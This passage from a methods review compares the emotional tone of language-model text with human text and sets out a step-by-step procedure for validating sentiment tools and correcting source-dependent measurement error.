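| Disgust | 17 | Gemini 1, Mistral 1 |
| Joy | 92 | GPT-4o 97, Mistral 99 |

The cheerful scores for angry tweets are not a general pattern. Jais's sad tweets scored almost as low as human ones, and Gemini's and Mistral's tweets expressing disgust scored lower than human ones. Alsadhan reported only two models for each emotion, choosing results that were either clearly different from the human score or close to it, so the table can't be used to estimate how often model scores differ clearly from human ones.

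Many scores sit at one end of the scale because they come from counting words in very short texts. The model-written tweets had a median length of 17 tokens, so a single listed word makes up about 6% of a typical tweet and can decide its score. The ban on naming the emotion may also have raised the Tone scores. The Arabic half of the study provides no evidence on this, because it covered personality traits and did not use LIWC.

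*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* comes closest to measuring expressed distress. In it, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each wrote 360 posts in the role of a person with a disability. VADER labelled 96.4% to 99.7% of these posts as positive, depending on the model, but it labelled 53% of about 1,250 Reddit posts by people with disabilities as negative. Length can't explain the gap, since the models' posts averaged 222 to 248 tokens and the Reddit posts averaged 208.

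The researchers also ran a classifier trained to find signs of depression in social-media posts. It flagged 20% of the Reddit posts as severe and another 26% as moderate. It flagged none of GPT-4o mini's posts, although the prompt for 60 of them asked the model to imagine being a person with depression.

The two sets of posts had different purposes, however. The prompts asked the models to introduce themselves on social media and then, for example, describe their day. The Reddit posts came from six forums, including one about depression, where people often write because something has gone wrong. People introducing themselves to strangers probably sound more cheerful than people asking for help. Nobody checked the depression classifier's accuracy on model-written posts, either. Still, classifier errors and the word "introducing" are unlikely to fully explain a result of 0 out of 60, and GPT-4o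 mini very probably expressed less distress than people with depression do.

### One set of answers, two very different gaps

If a gap in valence between human and model text were a stable property of the writing, two reasonable tools should find gaps of similar size. *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* (Ha and O'Donoghue, 2024) compared VADER with TextBlob, both lexicon tools that score valence from −1 to +1, on answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions.

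| Questions | Average words, people / ChatGPT | VADER, people / ChatGPT | TextBlob, people / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82 / 196 | 0.34 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Finance | 176 / 233 | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| General knowledge | 31 / 356 | 0.11 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.09 |
| Computer science | 193 / 183 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.07 |

The tools agree on which source is more positive for every topic, but not on the size of the difference. On finance questions, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.28 higher than people's with VADER and 0.02 higher with TextBlob. TextBlob's narrower spread of scores doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the VADER gap is about half a standard deviation and the TextBlob gap about a twentieth of one. Depending on the tool it used, a paper could report that ChatGPT is clearly more positive than people about finance or that there is almost no difference.

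Length explains some of the gap. ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions were more than ten times as long as people's, and VADER's compound score becomes more extreme as emotion words accumulate. This can push scores in either direction. ChatGPT's medical answers averaged only 0.08, but their standard deviation was 0.79, so many scored close to −1 or +1. Long answers full of words for illness get the lowest scores, and long reassuring ones get the highest. But length can't be the whole explanation, because on computer-science questions the answers were about equally long and the scores still differed by 0.18.

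The study's significance tests are less trustworthy than its averages. Ha and O'Donoghue report the same test statistic, to four decimal places, for finance, general knowledge and computer science. Three different sets of answers would almost never produce identical values, so this is probably a copying error.

### Which explanation fits best

The table sets the direction of each result beside the human text and the task.

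| Study | Human text | Model's task | Model text compared with the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, on the Warwick experiment | tweets | rephrase | more neutral, especially when negative |
| *CLEAR* | mildly positive arguments | improve | slightly less positive |
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | essays on self-driving cars | revise | more positive and more negative words |
| Xu and colleagues | climate posts | reply or continue | more neutral |
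| *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* | posts in disability forums | introduce oneself in a role | far more positive |
| Mansfield and colleagues | academic prose | continue | less neutral, more approving |
| Ha and O’Donoghue | answers to questions | answer | more positive, except on medicine |

Most of these results fit the idea that the models wrote in a moderately positive tone by default. Next to negative or heated posts, that tone looks neutral or cheerful, and next to dry prose it looks enthusiastic. The revised essays are the main exception, because the models added negative words as well as positive ones. The effect of a default tone is also hard to separate from the effects of each study's design, so the most useful evidence comes from comparisons that changed only one thing.

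Xu and colleagues had the same models reply to posts and continue them, then scored both kinds of text with the same classifier. Anger and fear generally scored higher in the continuations. A model replies to a post as an assistant but has to continue it in the author's role, so studies of replies can't support a claim about how a model writes in general.

In experiments by Pagan and colleagues, adding examples of a user's own replies to the prompt made the models' text harder to detect by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts made it harder by a further 2 to 10. Adding a description of the user's personality had almost no effect. Some of the "emotional flatness" in studies with bare prompts could therefore arise because the models had too little information about whom to sound like.

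Every model received the academic texts in the same form, so neither the human texts nor the classifier's training can explain the 18.6-point difference in the share of neutral sentences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. The classifier's errors could still explain part of it, if it misclassifies one model's text more often than the other's. A model's size seems to matter less than its training. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, text from Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than text from smaller models, and versions that had not been trained to follow instructions sounded more human than those that had.

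None of these studies varied only the length of the text. The differences in the disability posts and the computer-science answers persisted at similar lengths, so a gap can occur without a difference in length. Length could still account for much of a gap measured with VADER's compound score.

The choice of tool changed the conclusion about the climate replies from "positive" to "neutral" and changed the size of the finance gap by a factor of 14. This is the strongest reason for caution, since a researcher can change the result without changing any posts. Nearly all of the comparisons also lack reader ratings of the model text, so they can't show which tool was more accurate. For the 15,000 posts, the safest prediction from this literature is that models A and B will score as more positive than people on VADER. The literature doesn't support a prediction of how large the difference will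 be or whether readers would agree.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The findings describe those versions under particular prompts, and there is direct evidence that they don't always hold for newer models. In academic writing, GPT-4o's text received the admiration label more than five times as often as people's, but GPT-5 Mini's received it slightly less often than people's. The approval label remained about twice as common as in human text.

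Some of these changes are deliberate. Mansfield and colleagues point to user complaints in August 2025 that ChatGPT had become cold after OpenAI reduced its excessive positivity. A company can change a product's emotional tone between versions, so a comparison made with last year's model may now be wrong about whether model text is more or less positive than human text.

There is little evidence on models from 2026. *DSIPA* tested GPT-5.2 and older models on texts from five areas, including news, student essays and online comments. But its finding is about how much sentiment scores change when a text is rewritten, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 writes more positively than people or expresses distress and frustration less often.

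## Testing a measure before comparing models

Few of the published comparisons had readers rate the model text, so it is hard to tell how much of each reported gap came from the tool. A researcher scoring the 15,000 posts can find out by first testing the tool on a few hundred of them. Many researchers skip this test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models and found that a large fraction recommend the practice without rigorous validation. The test has seven steps.

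### 1. Write down the claim and the construct

"Model A is more positive than people" is too vague to test. A testable version is "Adult English speakers will rate model A's posts at least 0.1 more positive, on a scale from −1 to +1, than people's posts on the same topics." It specifies the readers, the posts, the scale and the smallest difference that matters.

The construct, the quality that the score is meant to capture, needs a written definition. For expressed valence, the definition should settle how to score common cases, such as a post that reports a flood without comment or a neutral announcement that ends "I'd love to hear your thoughts".

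*Validating LLMs in social science* reviewed 50 measurement tasks, of which 29 referred to the concept by only a word or short phrase and four gave detailed rules for what to include and exclude. One prompt asked a model whether posts were offensive without defining *offensive*, so its labels depended on a meaning that nobody could inspect. A detailed definition in the prompt can lower a model's performance, but the researcher still needs the definition to judge the results.

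The definition has failed if two members of the team apply it to 20 posts and disagree about cases it was supposed to settle. It also helps to write down which results would be implausible. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, describe a classifier from Ikram's master's dissertation that labelled 255,446 comments about UK economic policy. Positive was the most common label in every policy category, although the period included a cost-of-living crisis. They suspect the training labels, which came from VADER, caused this.

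### 2. Draw a validation sample from every source

The validation sample is the set of posts that people will rate. It has to include posts from every source, because a tool's errors on human posts may be a poor guide to its errors on model A's. In this example it has 200 posts from each source, 600 in all.

A purely random sample would contain few posts with extreme scores. A better sample divides each source's posts into groups by score, with a separate group for posts that contain no matched words, and draws from every group. Ikram and Haig plan a similar sample of 1,000 to 1,500 comments, grouped by platform, event and predicted label. They will record each comment's chance of selection so they can weight the results to represent the full collection.

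An unweighted sample can hide the difference the researcher is looking for. For example, the tool might make the same errors on both sources within each group, and 50 of the 200 posts drawn from each source might have no matched words.

| | People | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all posts with no matched words | 30% | 10% |
| Mean error on those posts | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mean error on other posts | +0.05 | +0.05 |
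| Mean error in the sample, unweighted | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |
| Mean error, weighted to all posts | +0.005 | +0.035 |

The unweighted figures are identical, but the tool overstates the average for model A's posts by 0.03 more than the average for people's posts, because model A writes fewer posts with no matched words than people do.

Sources can also differ in topic. Ikram and Haig will compare platforms only on comments about the same events, and they fixed a list of 15 budgets and other announcements before counting any comments. The equivalent for the 15,000 posts would be to sample the same topics from each source.

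Some samples of rated posts are too small to be useful. *Validating LLMs in social science* found one that covered 50 of 68,000 posts. If a tool labels 80% of 50 posts correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. An emotion found in 2% of posts would appear about once in a sample that size. A researcher who adjusts a prompt or word list after seeing the ratings also needs a second set of rated posts for the final test, because the first set will make the adjusted tool look better than it is.

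### 3. Hide the source and have several people rate each post

Raters who know that a chatbot wrote a post may judge it differently, so the researcher should mix the posts, remove any names and show them in random order. The raters should not see the tool's scores either. For the dissertation, Ikram labelled 200 posts by hand while looking at VADER's label for each one, then compared the two sets of labels. The kappa was 0.78, but seeing VADER's labels first probably raised it.

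Valence and intensity need separate questions, preferably in separate sessions. A rater who answers both at once may let one answer influence the other, for example by scoring every intense post as very negative or very positive. Here, raters score valence from −3 to +3, and the researcher divides by 3 to get a scale from −1 to +1.

The next task is to measure how far the raters agree. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that conclusions from coded data can be trusted only after someone has demonstrated the coding's reliability. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form of a widely used measure:

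alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works for any number of raters and for numerical ratings. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference between two scores. Here are four posts rated by two people.

| Post | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Squared difference |
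|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is 1.5, the average of the last column. The expected disagreement is 8, the average squared difference over all 28 possible pairs of the eight ratings, regardless of which post each belongs to. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5 ÷ 8, or 0.81. A common rule of thumb, from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

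Alpha also limits how closely any tool's scores can be expected to match human ratings. According to the documentation for the R package *krippendorffsalpha*, the squared-difference version of alpha fits a standard statistical model in which agreement is a positive correlation between ratings of the same item. An alpha of 0.5 therefore means roughly that two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. By the formula for the reliability of an average, the mean of five such raters has a reliability of 0.83. Even a perfect tool would correlate with that mean at only √0.83, or about 0.91, because the ratings still contain noise. A tool that reaches 0.80 is therefore about 0.11 below the maximum, rather than 0.20.

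A low alpha may mean the definition is unclear, or that readers see different things in the posts. The raters can discuss their disagreements, improve the definition and rate a fresh set, but the paper should report the agreement measured before any discussion. If alpha stays near 0.2, the researcher should drop the claim or find a quantity that readers can judge more consistently.

### 4. Report errors separately for each source

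Three figures describe a tool's performance on text from a given source. Accuracy is how close individual scores are to the human ratings or, if the tool assigns labels, the share that match the human labels. Mean error is the average of score minus rating. The slope is how much the human rating rises, on average, when the score rises by 1.

Computing mean error requires scores and ratings on the same scale, and a VADER compound score of 0.5 need not correspond to a rating of 0.5. The researcher can convert scores to ratings with one straight line fitted to all the sources together. Fitting a separate line for each source would remove the errors the test is meant to find.

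For a comparison of averages, mean error matters most. Suppose the errors on single posts have a standard deviation of 0.4 and people have rated 200 posts per source:

margin (95%) = 1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √200 = 0.055

If the mean error is +0.09 for model A and +0.01 for people, pooling them would give +0.05, which is wrong for both. Each mean error has a margin of 0.055, so the difference of 0.08 has a margin of 0.055 × √2, or 0.078. The tool's scores are therefore probably biased toward model A, but by an uncertain amount. Reducing the margin on each mean error to 0.02 would take about 1,540 rated posts per source. The tool is unsuitable for this comparison if the difference in mean error could plausibly be as large as the smallest gap that matters, unless the researcher corrects the estimate.

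Correlation is the figure that papers report most often, and it can be badly misleading when sources differ in how varied their posts are. Take a model that writes cautiously, so that its posts differ little in valence, and a tool that makes errors of the same size on its posts and on people's:

correlation = true spread ÷ √(true spread² + error spread²)

| | People | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
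| Spread (standard deviation) of true valence | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Spread of the tool's errors | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation between score and true valence | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Slope of true valence on score | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The correlation falls by nearly half although the tool is just as accurate on both sources, an effect called range restriction. The cautious model's posts differ less from one another, so errors of the same size make the score worse at ranking them. The average score for those posts is still as trustworthy as the average for the human posts. A low correlation for one model therefore does not show that the tool makes larger errors on it.

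Alpha has the same weakness. Suppose two raters score four of the cautious model's posts 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2. Their disagreements are as large as in the earlier example, but the expected disagreement is only 1, so alpha is −0.5 instead of 0.81. Reporting the average size of the disagreements beside alpha shows whether one source has a lower alpha because raters disagreed more about it or because its posts were more alike.

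A classifier's accuracy should also be broken down by label. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, ran Hartmann's seven-label classifier on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had three people rate 200 of the posts without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier matched the majority rating on 50.5% of posts, with a kappa of 0.22. It matched on 63.6% of comments, but kappa was almost the same (0.23), probably because so many comments are neutral that chance agreement is high.

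Most of the disagreements were between fear and neutral or between joy and neutral. One of the study's main findings, that fear dominates the non-neutral emotion in posts and comments, therefore depends on a distinction the classifier often got wrong. The raters agreed with each other only moderately on posts (a kappa of 0.455). They had deliberately included rare and ambiguous posts, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones. The sample contained no human-written posts, so it can't be used to test whether the classifier makes different errors on people's writing.

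### 5. Test whether the error depends on the source

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures the same thing in different groups of people, a property called measurement invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of it. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the construct in each group. Metric invariance adds equal slopes, so a one-unit rise in the construct has the same meaning in every group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which are the expected item scores when the construct is zero.

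A comparison of averages needs all three. If a tool scores each of model A's posts 0.1 too high, the slopes are still equal. The researcher could fairly compare how much more positive each source becomes when the topic is pleasant, but could not fairly judge which source is more positive overall.

With one score per post, a regression gives a simple version of the test:

human rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × source + b₃ × (score × source)

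In the regression rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × source + b₃ × score × source, source is 0 for people and 1 for model A. If b₂ and b₃ are both 0, a given score corresponds to the same average rating whoever wrote the post. If the estimates of b₀ to b₃ are instead −0.05, 0.8, −0.10 and −0.2, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a rating of 0.35 for a human post and 0.15 for one of model A's, so the tool scores model A's posts too favorably compared with human posts. *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* warns that a single equation for groups with different measurement properties can have a biased intercept and slope.

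This regression can show a difference between sources even when the tool's errors are the same for both. In the cautious-model table, the errors were identical, yet the slopes were 0.74 for people and 0.20 for the model, so b₃ would be about −0.54. The intercepts can differ too. If people's posts really average 0 and the cautious model's average 0.3, then for a score of 0 the regression predicts a true valence of about 0 for people but 0.24 for the model, because a noisy score of 0 from a source that averages 0.3 is probably too low.

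Research on test bias suggests that such false alarms are common. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, predicted students' first-year grades from admissions scores, ethnic group and their product, using data from 176 colleges and universities. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant intercept differences stopped being significant once the analysis allowed for random error in the scores. But some differences were in the test itself, and on the mathematics section Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying mathematics ability.

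Two checks help to tell a false alarm from a real problem. The first is to compare the mean error for each source, which random error leaves unchanged. If b₂ or b₃ is large but the mean errors are equal, the sources probably just differ in average or spread. The second is to reverse the regression and predict the score from the human rating. With precise ratings, the cautious model and people would have the same slope. Noisy ratings flatten this line too, especially for the cautious model, which is another reason to have several raters per post.

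Judging b₂ and b₃ by statistical significance alone is risky. Ikram and Haig point out that large samples make trivial differences significant, so they will rely on the size of the effect. With 200 posts per source, the opposite mistake is more likely, because a serious difference may not reach significance. The 95% intervals for b₂ and b₃ show whether the test could have detected a problem.

Ikram and Haig simulated platforms that had the same true sentiment each day but converted it into scores by different rules. An index that pooled the scores had the wrong sign on an average of 13.8 of 60 days, compared with 0.8 days for an index that corrected for each platform's rule. The pooled index was wrong on 4.5 days when the rules differed half as much, and on 42.9 days when they differed one and a half times as much. The result also depended on where true sentiment lay relative to the platforms'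 combined bias. When true sentiment started at −0.1 instead of 0.1, the pooled index never had the wrong sign. Ikram and Haig chose the settings to illustrate the problem of unequal measurement, so the numbers are not estimates for real platforms. But the same logic applies to a gap between two sources. Unequal errors reverse the gap only if the difference between them runs in the opposite direction and is larger than the gap.

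Sources sometimes pass the test. Ikram and Haig cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that applied eight models trained on Facebook text to the Facebook posts and text messages of the same 120 people. For six of the models, the link between scores and self-reports did not differ significantly between posts and messages, although a sample of 120 would miss modest differences. Ikram and Haig treat even a good result as diagnostic evidence that does not justify treating scores from different platforms as interchangeable.

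### 6. Change the posts and see whether the scores move

In a change test, the researcher alters one feature of the posts and scores them again. Some versions need no human ratings, so they can be run on all 15,000 posts.

| Change | Effect on readers | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace curly apostrophes and quotation marks with straight ones | none | a source's average moves |
| Delete markdown symbols | almost none | a source's average moves |
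| Cut every post to the same number of words | some content disappears | the gap between sources changes much more than readers' ratings do |
| Remove topic words such as *war* from the tool's word list | none, because the posts stay the same | the gap shrinks sharply or the ranking changes |

For the first two changes, any shift in the score is the tool's error, since readers would find the same emotion in both versions. The researcher should record the average shift for each source. If deleting markdown raises model A's average by 0.04 and doesn't change the human average, 0.04 of the original difference between them came from formatting.

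The effect of cutting posts to equal length is harder to interpret. If model A's closing phrases are cheerful and the cut removes them, its score should fall, because readers would also find the shortened posts less cheerful. Having people rate both versions of perhaps 50 posts per source shows how much of the fall they notice. Cutting at the end of a sentence where possible also helps, because half a sentence may lose the *not* that reverses its meaning.

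Removing topic words works only for tools that use a word list. For a classifier or language-model rater, the researcher can write pairs of posts that differ only in topic, such as "Reading about the war for history class" and "Reading about the railways for history class", and compare their scores. *Validating LLMs in social science* recommends a related check, called discriminant validity, which tests whether a tool is measuring a neighbouring concept by mistake. The researcher could collect posts that report bad events in a flat tone and see whether the tool scores them as strongly negative. If it does, it is partly measuring how bad the events are. For a language-model rater, the researcher also needs to reword the prompt and see whether the scores change.

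The researcher has to run each change test separately on every source because the same change can shift the scores of human and model text by different amounts, as neutral rewriting did in *DSIPA*.

### 7. Repeat the comparison with a different kind of tool

The last step is to score all the posts again with a second tool and check whether the three sources keep the same order, because results can depend heavily on the tool. In *Two is better than one*, Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) used LIWC and the NRC Emotion Lexicon to score nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people aged 18 to 78, to test whether people express more positive emotion as they age. Both lists showed positive emotion rising until about age 50. After that, the LIWC scores dropped sharply, while the NRC scores kept rising until 65 and then levelled off.

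Czarnek and Stillwell traced most of the disagreement to words about politics. If two tools rank model A and people differently, the researcher should look for the cause in the same way. They can list the words that contribute most to each tool's gap, read the posts that contain them and decide which score is closer to what readers would find. The human ratings from the validation sample can often show which is closer.

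Two lexicons can agree on a wrong result if they share words or blind spots, so agreement between them, which Czarnek and Stillwell take as a sign of reliability, is not always enough. For example, three word lists all scored angry messages to a clinical trial as positive. The second tool should therefore be of a different kind from the first. If the first is VADER, the second could be a classifier trained on sentences labelled by people, but not one trained on VADER's own labels, because that would not be independent. Ikram's dissertation used two classifiers trained on VADER's labels. They gave 88.1% of comments the same label and ranked the policy categories almost identically, but found different shares of positive and negative comments. Ikram and Haig will add a model with no connection to VADER and will treat a platform difference as real only if both tools find it.

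*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) recommends four checks for any finding based on a word list: testing whether it holds for other speakers or subjects, comparing it with the results of a context-aware classifier on all the data, repeating that comparison with a second model trained independently, and reading individual errors to see what caused them.

Three sources can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tools would agree by chance one time in six. Agreement on the ranking is therefore modest evidence, and agreement on the size of the gaps between sources is more convincing.

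Neither a language model nor a ready-made tool such as LIWC should serve as the standard for the other. *Validating LLMs in social science* found eight tasks in which researchers checked a language model against such a tool. In six of them, the researchers had mostly not tested the tool on their own texts, so agreement with it was weak evidence that the model's measurements were valid.

### Objections to full validation

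The most common objection is cost. Five people answering two questions about 600 posts make 6,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is about 17 hours of work, or roughly $250 at $15 an hour, which is small compared with the other costs of most studies. Preparing the definition and training the raters will take longer. A researcher making claims only about valence can drop the intensity question, which halves the number of judgements. Cost is a more serious obstacle when the raters must be experts or the posts are in many languages. For such cases, *When Certainty Is an Artifact* suggests using language models from two or more providers to check each other. This can reveal one provider's bias, but it doesn't fully replace people, since the models may share a preference for polite prose.

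A second objection is that people disagree too much about emotion to provide a standard. Mohammad's survey reports that annotators agree much less on valence and emotion than on tasks such as identifying parts of speech. But random disagreement largely cancels in a mean error over 200 posts, as a tool's random errors do. It affects correlations more, and the ceiling from step 3 allows for that.

Systematic disagreement among raters is harder to deal with. If younger readers find a post funny and older readers find it rude, an average describes neither group. Mohammad warns that majority voting can present one group's perception as the correct one, and releases individual annotations for many word lists. Keeping the individual ratings lets a researcher test whether the ranking of models depends on who did the rating. *How we do things with words* (2019) also suggests checking both the machine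 and human labels again, so that raters' mistakes don't automatically count against the tool.

Raters may also guess which posts came from a model, even when the researcher hides the source. Pagan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people routinely miss the cues that separate human from machine text, so these guesses will often be wrong. But even a wrong guess can influence a rating. Researchers can ask raters to guess the source after they finish, then check whether posts they took for machine-written received lower ratings, but the rating may have prompted the guess. For a cleaner test, researchers can show a separate group of raters the same posts, each randomly labeled "written by a person" or "written by an AI". Any average difference in ratings between the two labels is then the effect of what raters believe about the source.

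Finally, human ratings can share an error with the tool. Ikram and Haig note that if people express the same opinion more harshly on one platform than on another, human readers and the classifier will both pick up the harsher wording, so checking against human ratings won't remove the difference. This is a serious problem for a study of opinion, but it matters less for the 15,000 posts, where the claim is about expressed emotion. If readers find model A's posts more cheerful than people's posts, the model's posts are more cheerful in the sense the researcher wrote down in step 1.

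## Estimating and reporting the difference between sources

With a validation sample, a researcher can estimate a tool's error on each source and correct the comparison for it. This corrects only for the tool's errors. If the human posts are about floods and model A's are about holidays, the difference between their scores will mostly reflect the topics, even if the tool scores every post perfectly.

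### Giving every source the same task

The simplest way to match topics is to have every source reply to the same posts. The researcher could collect 1,000 parent posts (posts that people have replied to), pick five human replies to each at random, and have models A and B each write five replies to every post. This gives 5,000 replies per source, and every model reply has human replies to compare it with. The climate study by Xu and colleagues lacked that human baseline.

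*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) used a matched design, in which people and AI agents commented on the same 120 posts. Average sentiment was 0.14 for people, 0.29 for agents with a generic prompt and 0.22 for agents with assigned personas. Assigning personas removed about half of the gap between agents and people, so any finding about model A is specific to the prompt used.

The methods section should give that prompt in full, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it), along with the model version, the temperature and any limit on length, because these details can affect the scores. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), a prompt with one human-written example per emotion scored 0.785 for conveying the requested emotion. A prompt with the same number of examples,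 by a different author and for a different request, scored 0.645.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make replies vary less, because this changes the behaviour under study. A model that answers a certain post cheerfully 60% of the time at its normal temperature may do so every time at 0.

Prompts should also ask for a specific length. Discarding replies that are too long is risky, because if people's longest replies are also their angriest, people will seem calmer than they are. Keeping every reply and running the equal-length test described in the validation steps is safer.

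### Why 5,000 replies count as fewer

Five replies to a post about a dead pet will probably all be sad, so the fifth adds less information than a reply to a new post would. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If a source has k replies to each parent post, and the scores of any two of them correlate at r, then:

effective number of posts = number of posts ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table gives the margin of error for one source's average when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and r is 0.4.

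| Design | Effective number of posts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 parent posts, 1 reply to each | 5,000 | ±0.014 |
| 1,000 parent posts, 5 replies to each | 1,923 | ±0.022 |
| 100 parent posts, 50 replies to each | 243 | ±0.063 |

A researcher who ignored the clusters would report ±0.014 for all three designs. The mistake can be just as large in practice. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

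When parent posts are scarce, collecting several replies per post still helps. With 1,000 parent posts, going from one reply each to five cuts the margin from ±0.031 to ±0.022, while going to fifty cuts it only to ±0.020.

The easiest way to handle clusters is to average each source's replies to a parent post, subtract the human average from the model's, and treat the 1,000 differences as the data:

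margin (95%) = 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of parent posts)

This is how *AI-human hybrid conversations* tested its gaps. Each kind of agent wrote 7,200 comments, but the tests compared one average per post, which gave 120 pairs. Pairing also removes noise, because some posts draw sad replies from everyone. If the two sources' averages for a post correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller puts the saving at a third in an example with that correlation, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

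Human posts can also cluster by writer. Pagan and colleagues used 5,000 human replies from X, 20 from each of 250 users, so one bad-tempered user could affect 20 scores. Taking at most one reply per person avoids this.

With three sources, a researcher can fit one equation with a term for each source and one for each parent post, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes. The bootstrap is more flexible, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a version for clustered data. The program draws 1,000 parent posts at random, allowing repeats, keeps every reply to each one and recomputes the gap. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

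*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a quick check on the whole procedure, called a null test, which compares two separate batches of replies from the same model. The gap between them should be about zero. If it is often larger than the margin, the margin is too small. A null test can't reveal source-dependent error, because the tool makes the same errors on both batches.

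### Correcting a share of posts

In the earlier example of source-dependent error, a tool reported that 25% of people's posts and 29% of model A's were negative, although the true share was 30% for both. The researcher can undo this with two figures from the validation sample. The hit rate is the share of truly negative posts that the tool finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

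true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

| | People | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 25% | 29% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Corrected share | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% | 24 ÷ 80 = 30% |

The formula is the earlier equation for the reported share, solved for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows.

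Each source needs its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the researcher pooled them, using a hit rate of 72.5% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5% for both sources, the corrected shares would be 27% for people and 33% for model A, and the false gap would grow from 4 points to 6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two language models judged other models' answers to biology questions. The true accuracy of one answering model was 4.8 points higher than that of the other. When the correction used the same error rates for both answering models, it put the better model 33 points behind according to one judge and 22 points behind according to the other. Both intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected results were also wrong, but by less.

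The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because the rates come from a limited number of ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that includes the uncertainty from both the full collection and the rated sample. The table applies the basic version of this formula to the example, with people rating 300 randomly chosen posts per source. It also includes the correction for averages, which works for shares if a negative post counts as 1 and any other post as 0.

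| Method | Expected gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected tool | 4 points | ±1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0 points | ±9.6 |
| Human ratings alone | 0 points | ±7.3 |
| Correction for averages | 0 points | ±6.1 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a wider margin of error than counting the negative posts among the 300 and ignoring the tool, because dividing by a difference of 0.5 for the human posts doubles every error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human ratings alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

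The Rogan-Gladen formula works even when the validation sample and the full collection contain different shares of negative posts. It assumes only that the hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both. A sample chosen to include extra posts with extreme scores breaks this assumption, so the researcher has to weight each rated post by the inverse of its chance of selection before computing the rates.

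The formula also fails when its error rates are estimated from too few labelled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, one error rate came from three labelled examples, and three of four corrected shares fell below zero. The formula also can't help when the tool flags nothing, because it turns a count of zero into zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker found no defects in a batch of conversations with an AI agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

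### Correcting an average

For an average score, the correction is simpler:

corrected average = average score of all posts + average of (human rating − score) in the validation sample

Survey statisticians had long used this idea for averages. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other statistics and gave it its name. Here is the version for averages, applied to the valence of the 15,000 posts, with 300 rated posts per source.

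| | Model A | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machine score, 5,000 posts | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average of rating minus score, 300 posts | −0.15 | +0.02 | |
| Corrected average | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The tool scored model A's posts 0.15 too high and people's 0.02 too low, so most of the gap came from the tool. If the differences between rating and score have a standard deviation of 0.4 for each source, then:

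margin (95%) = 1.96 × 0.4 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.064

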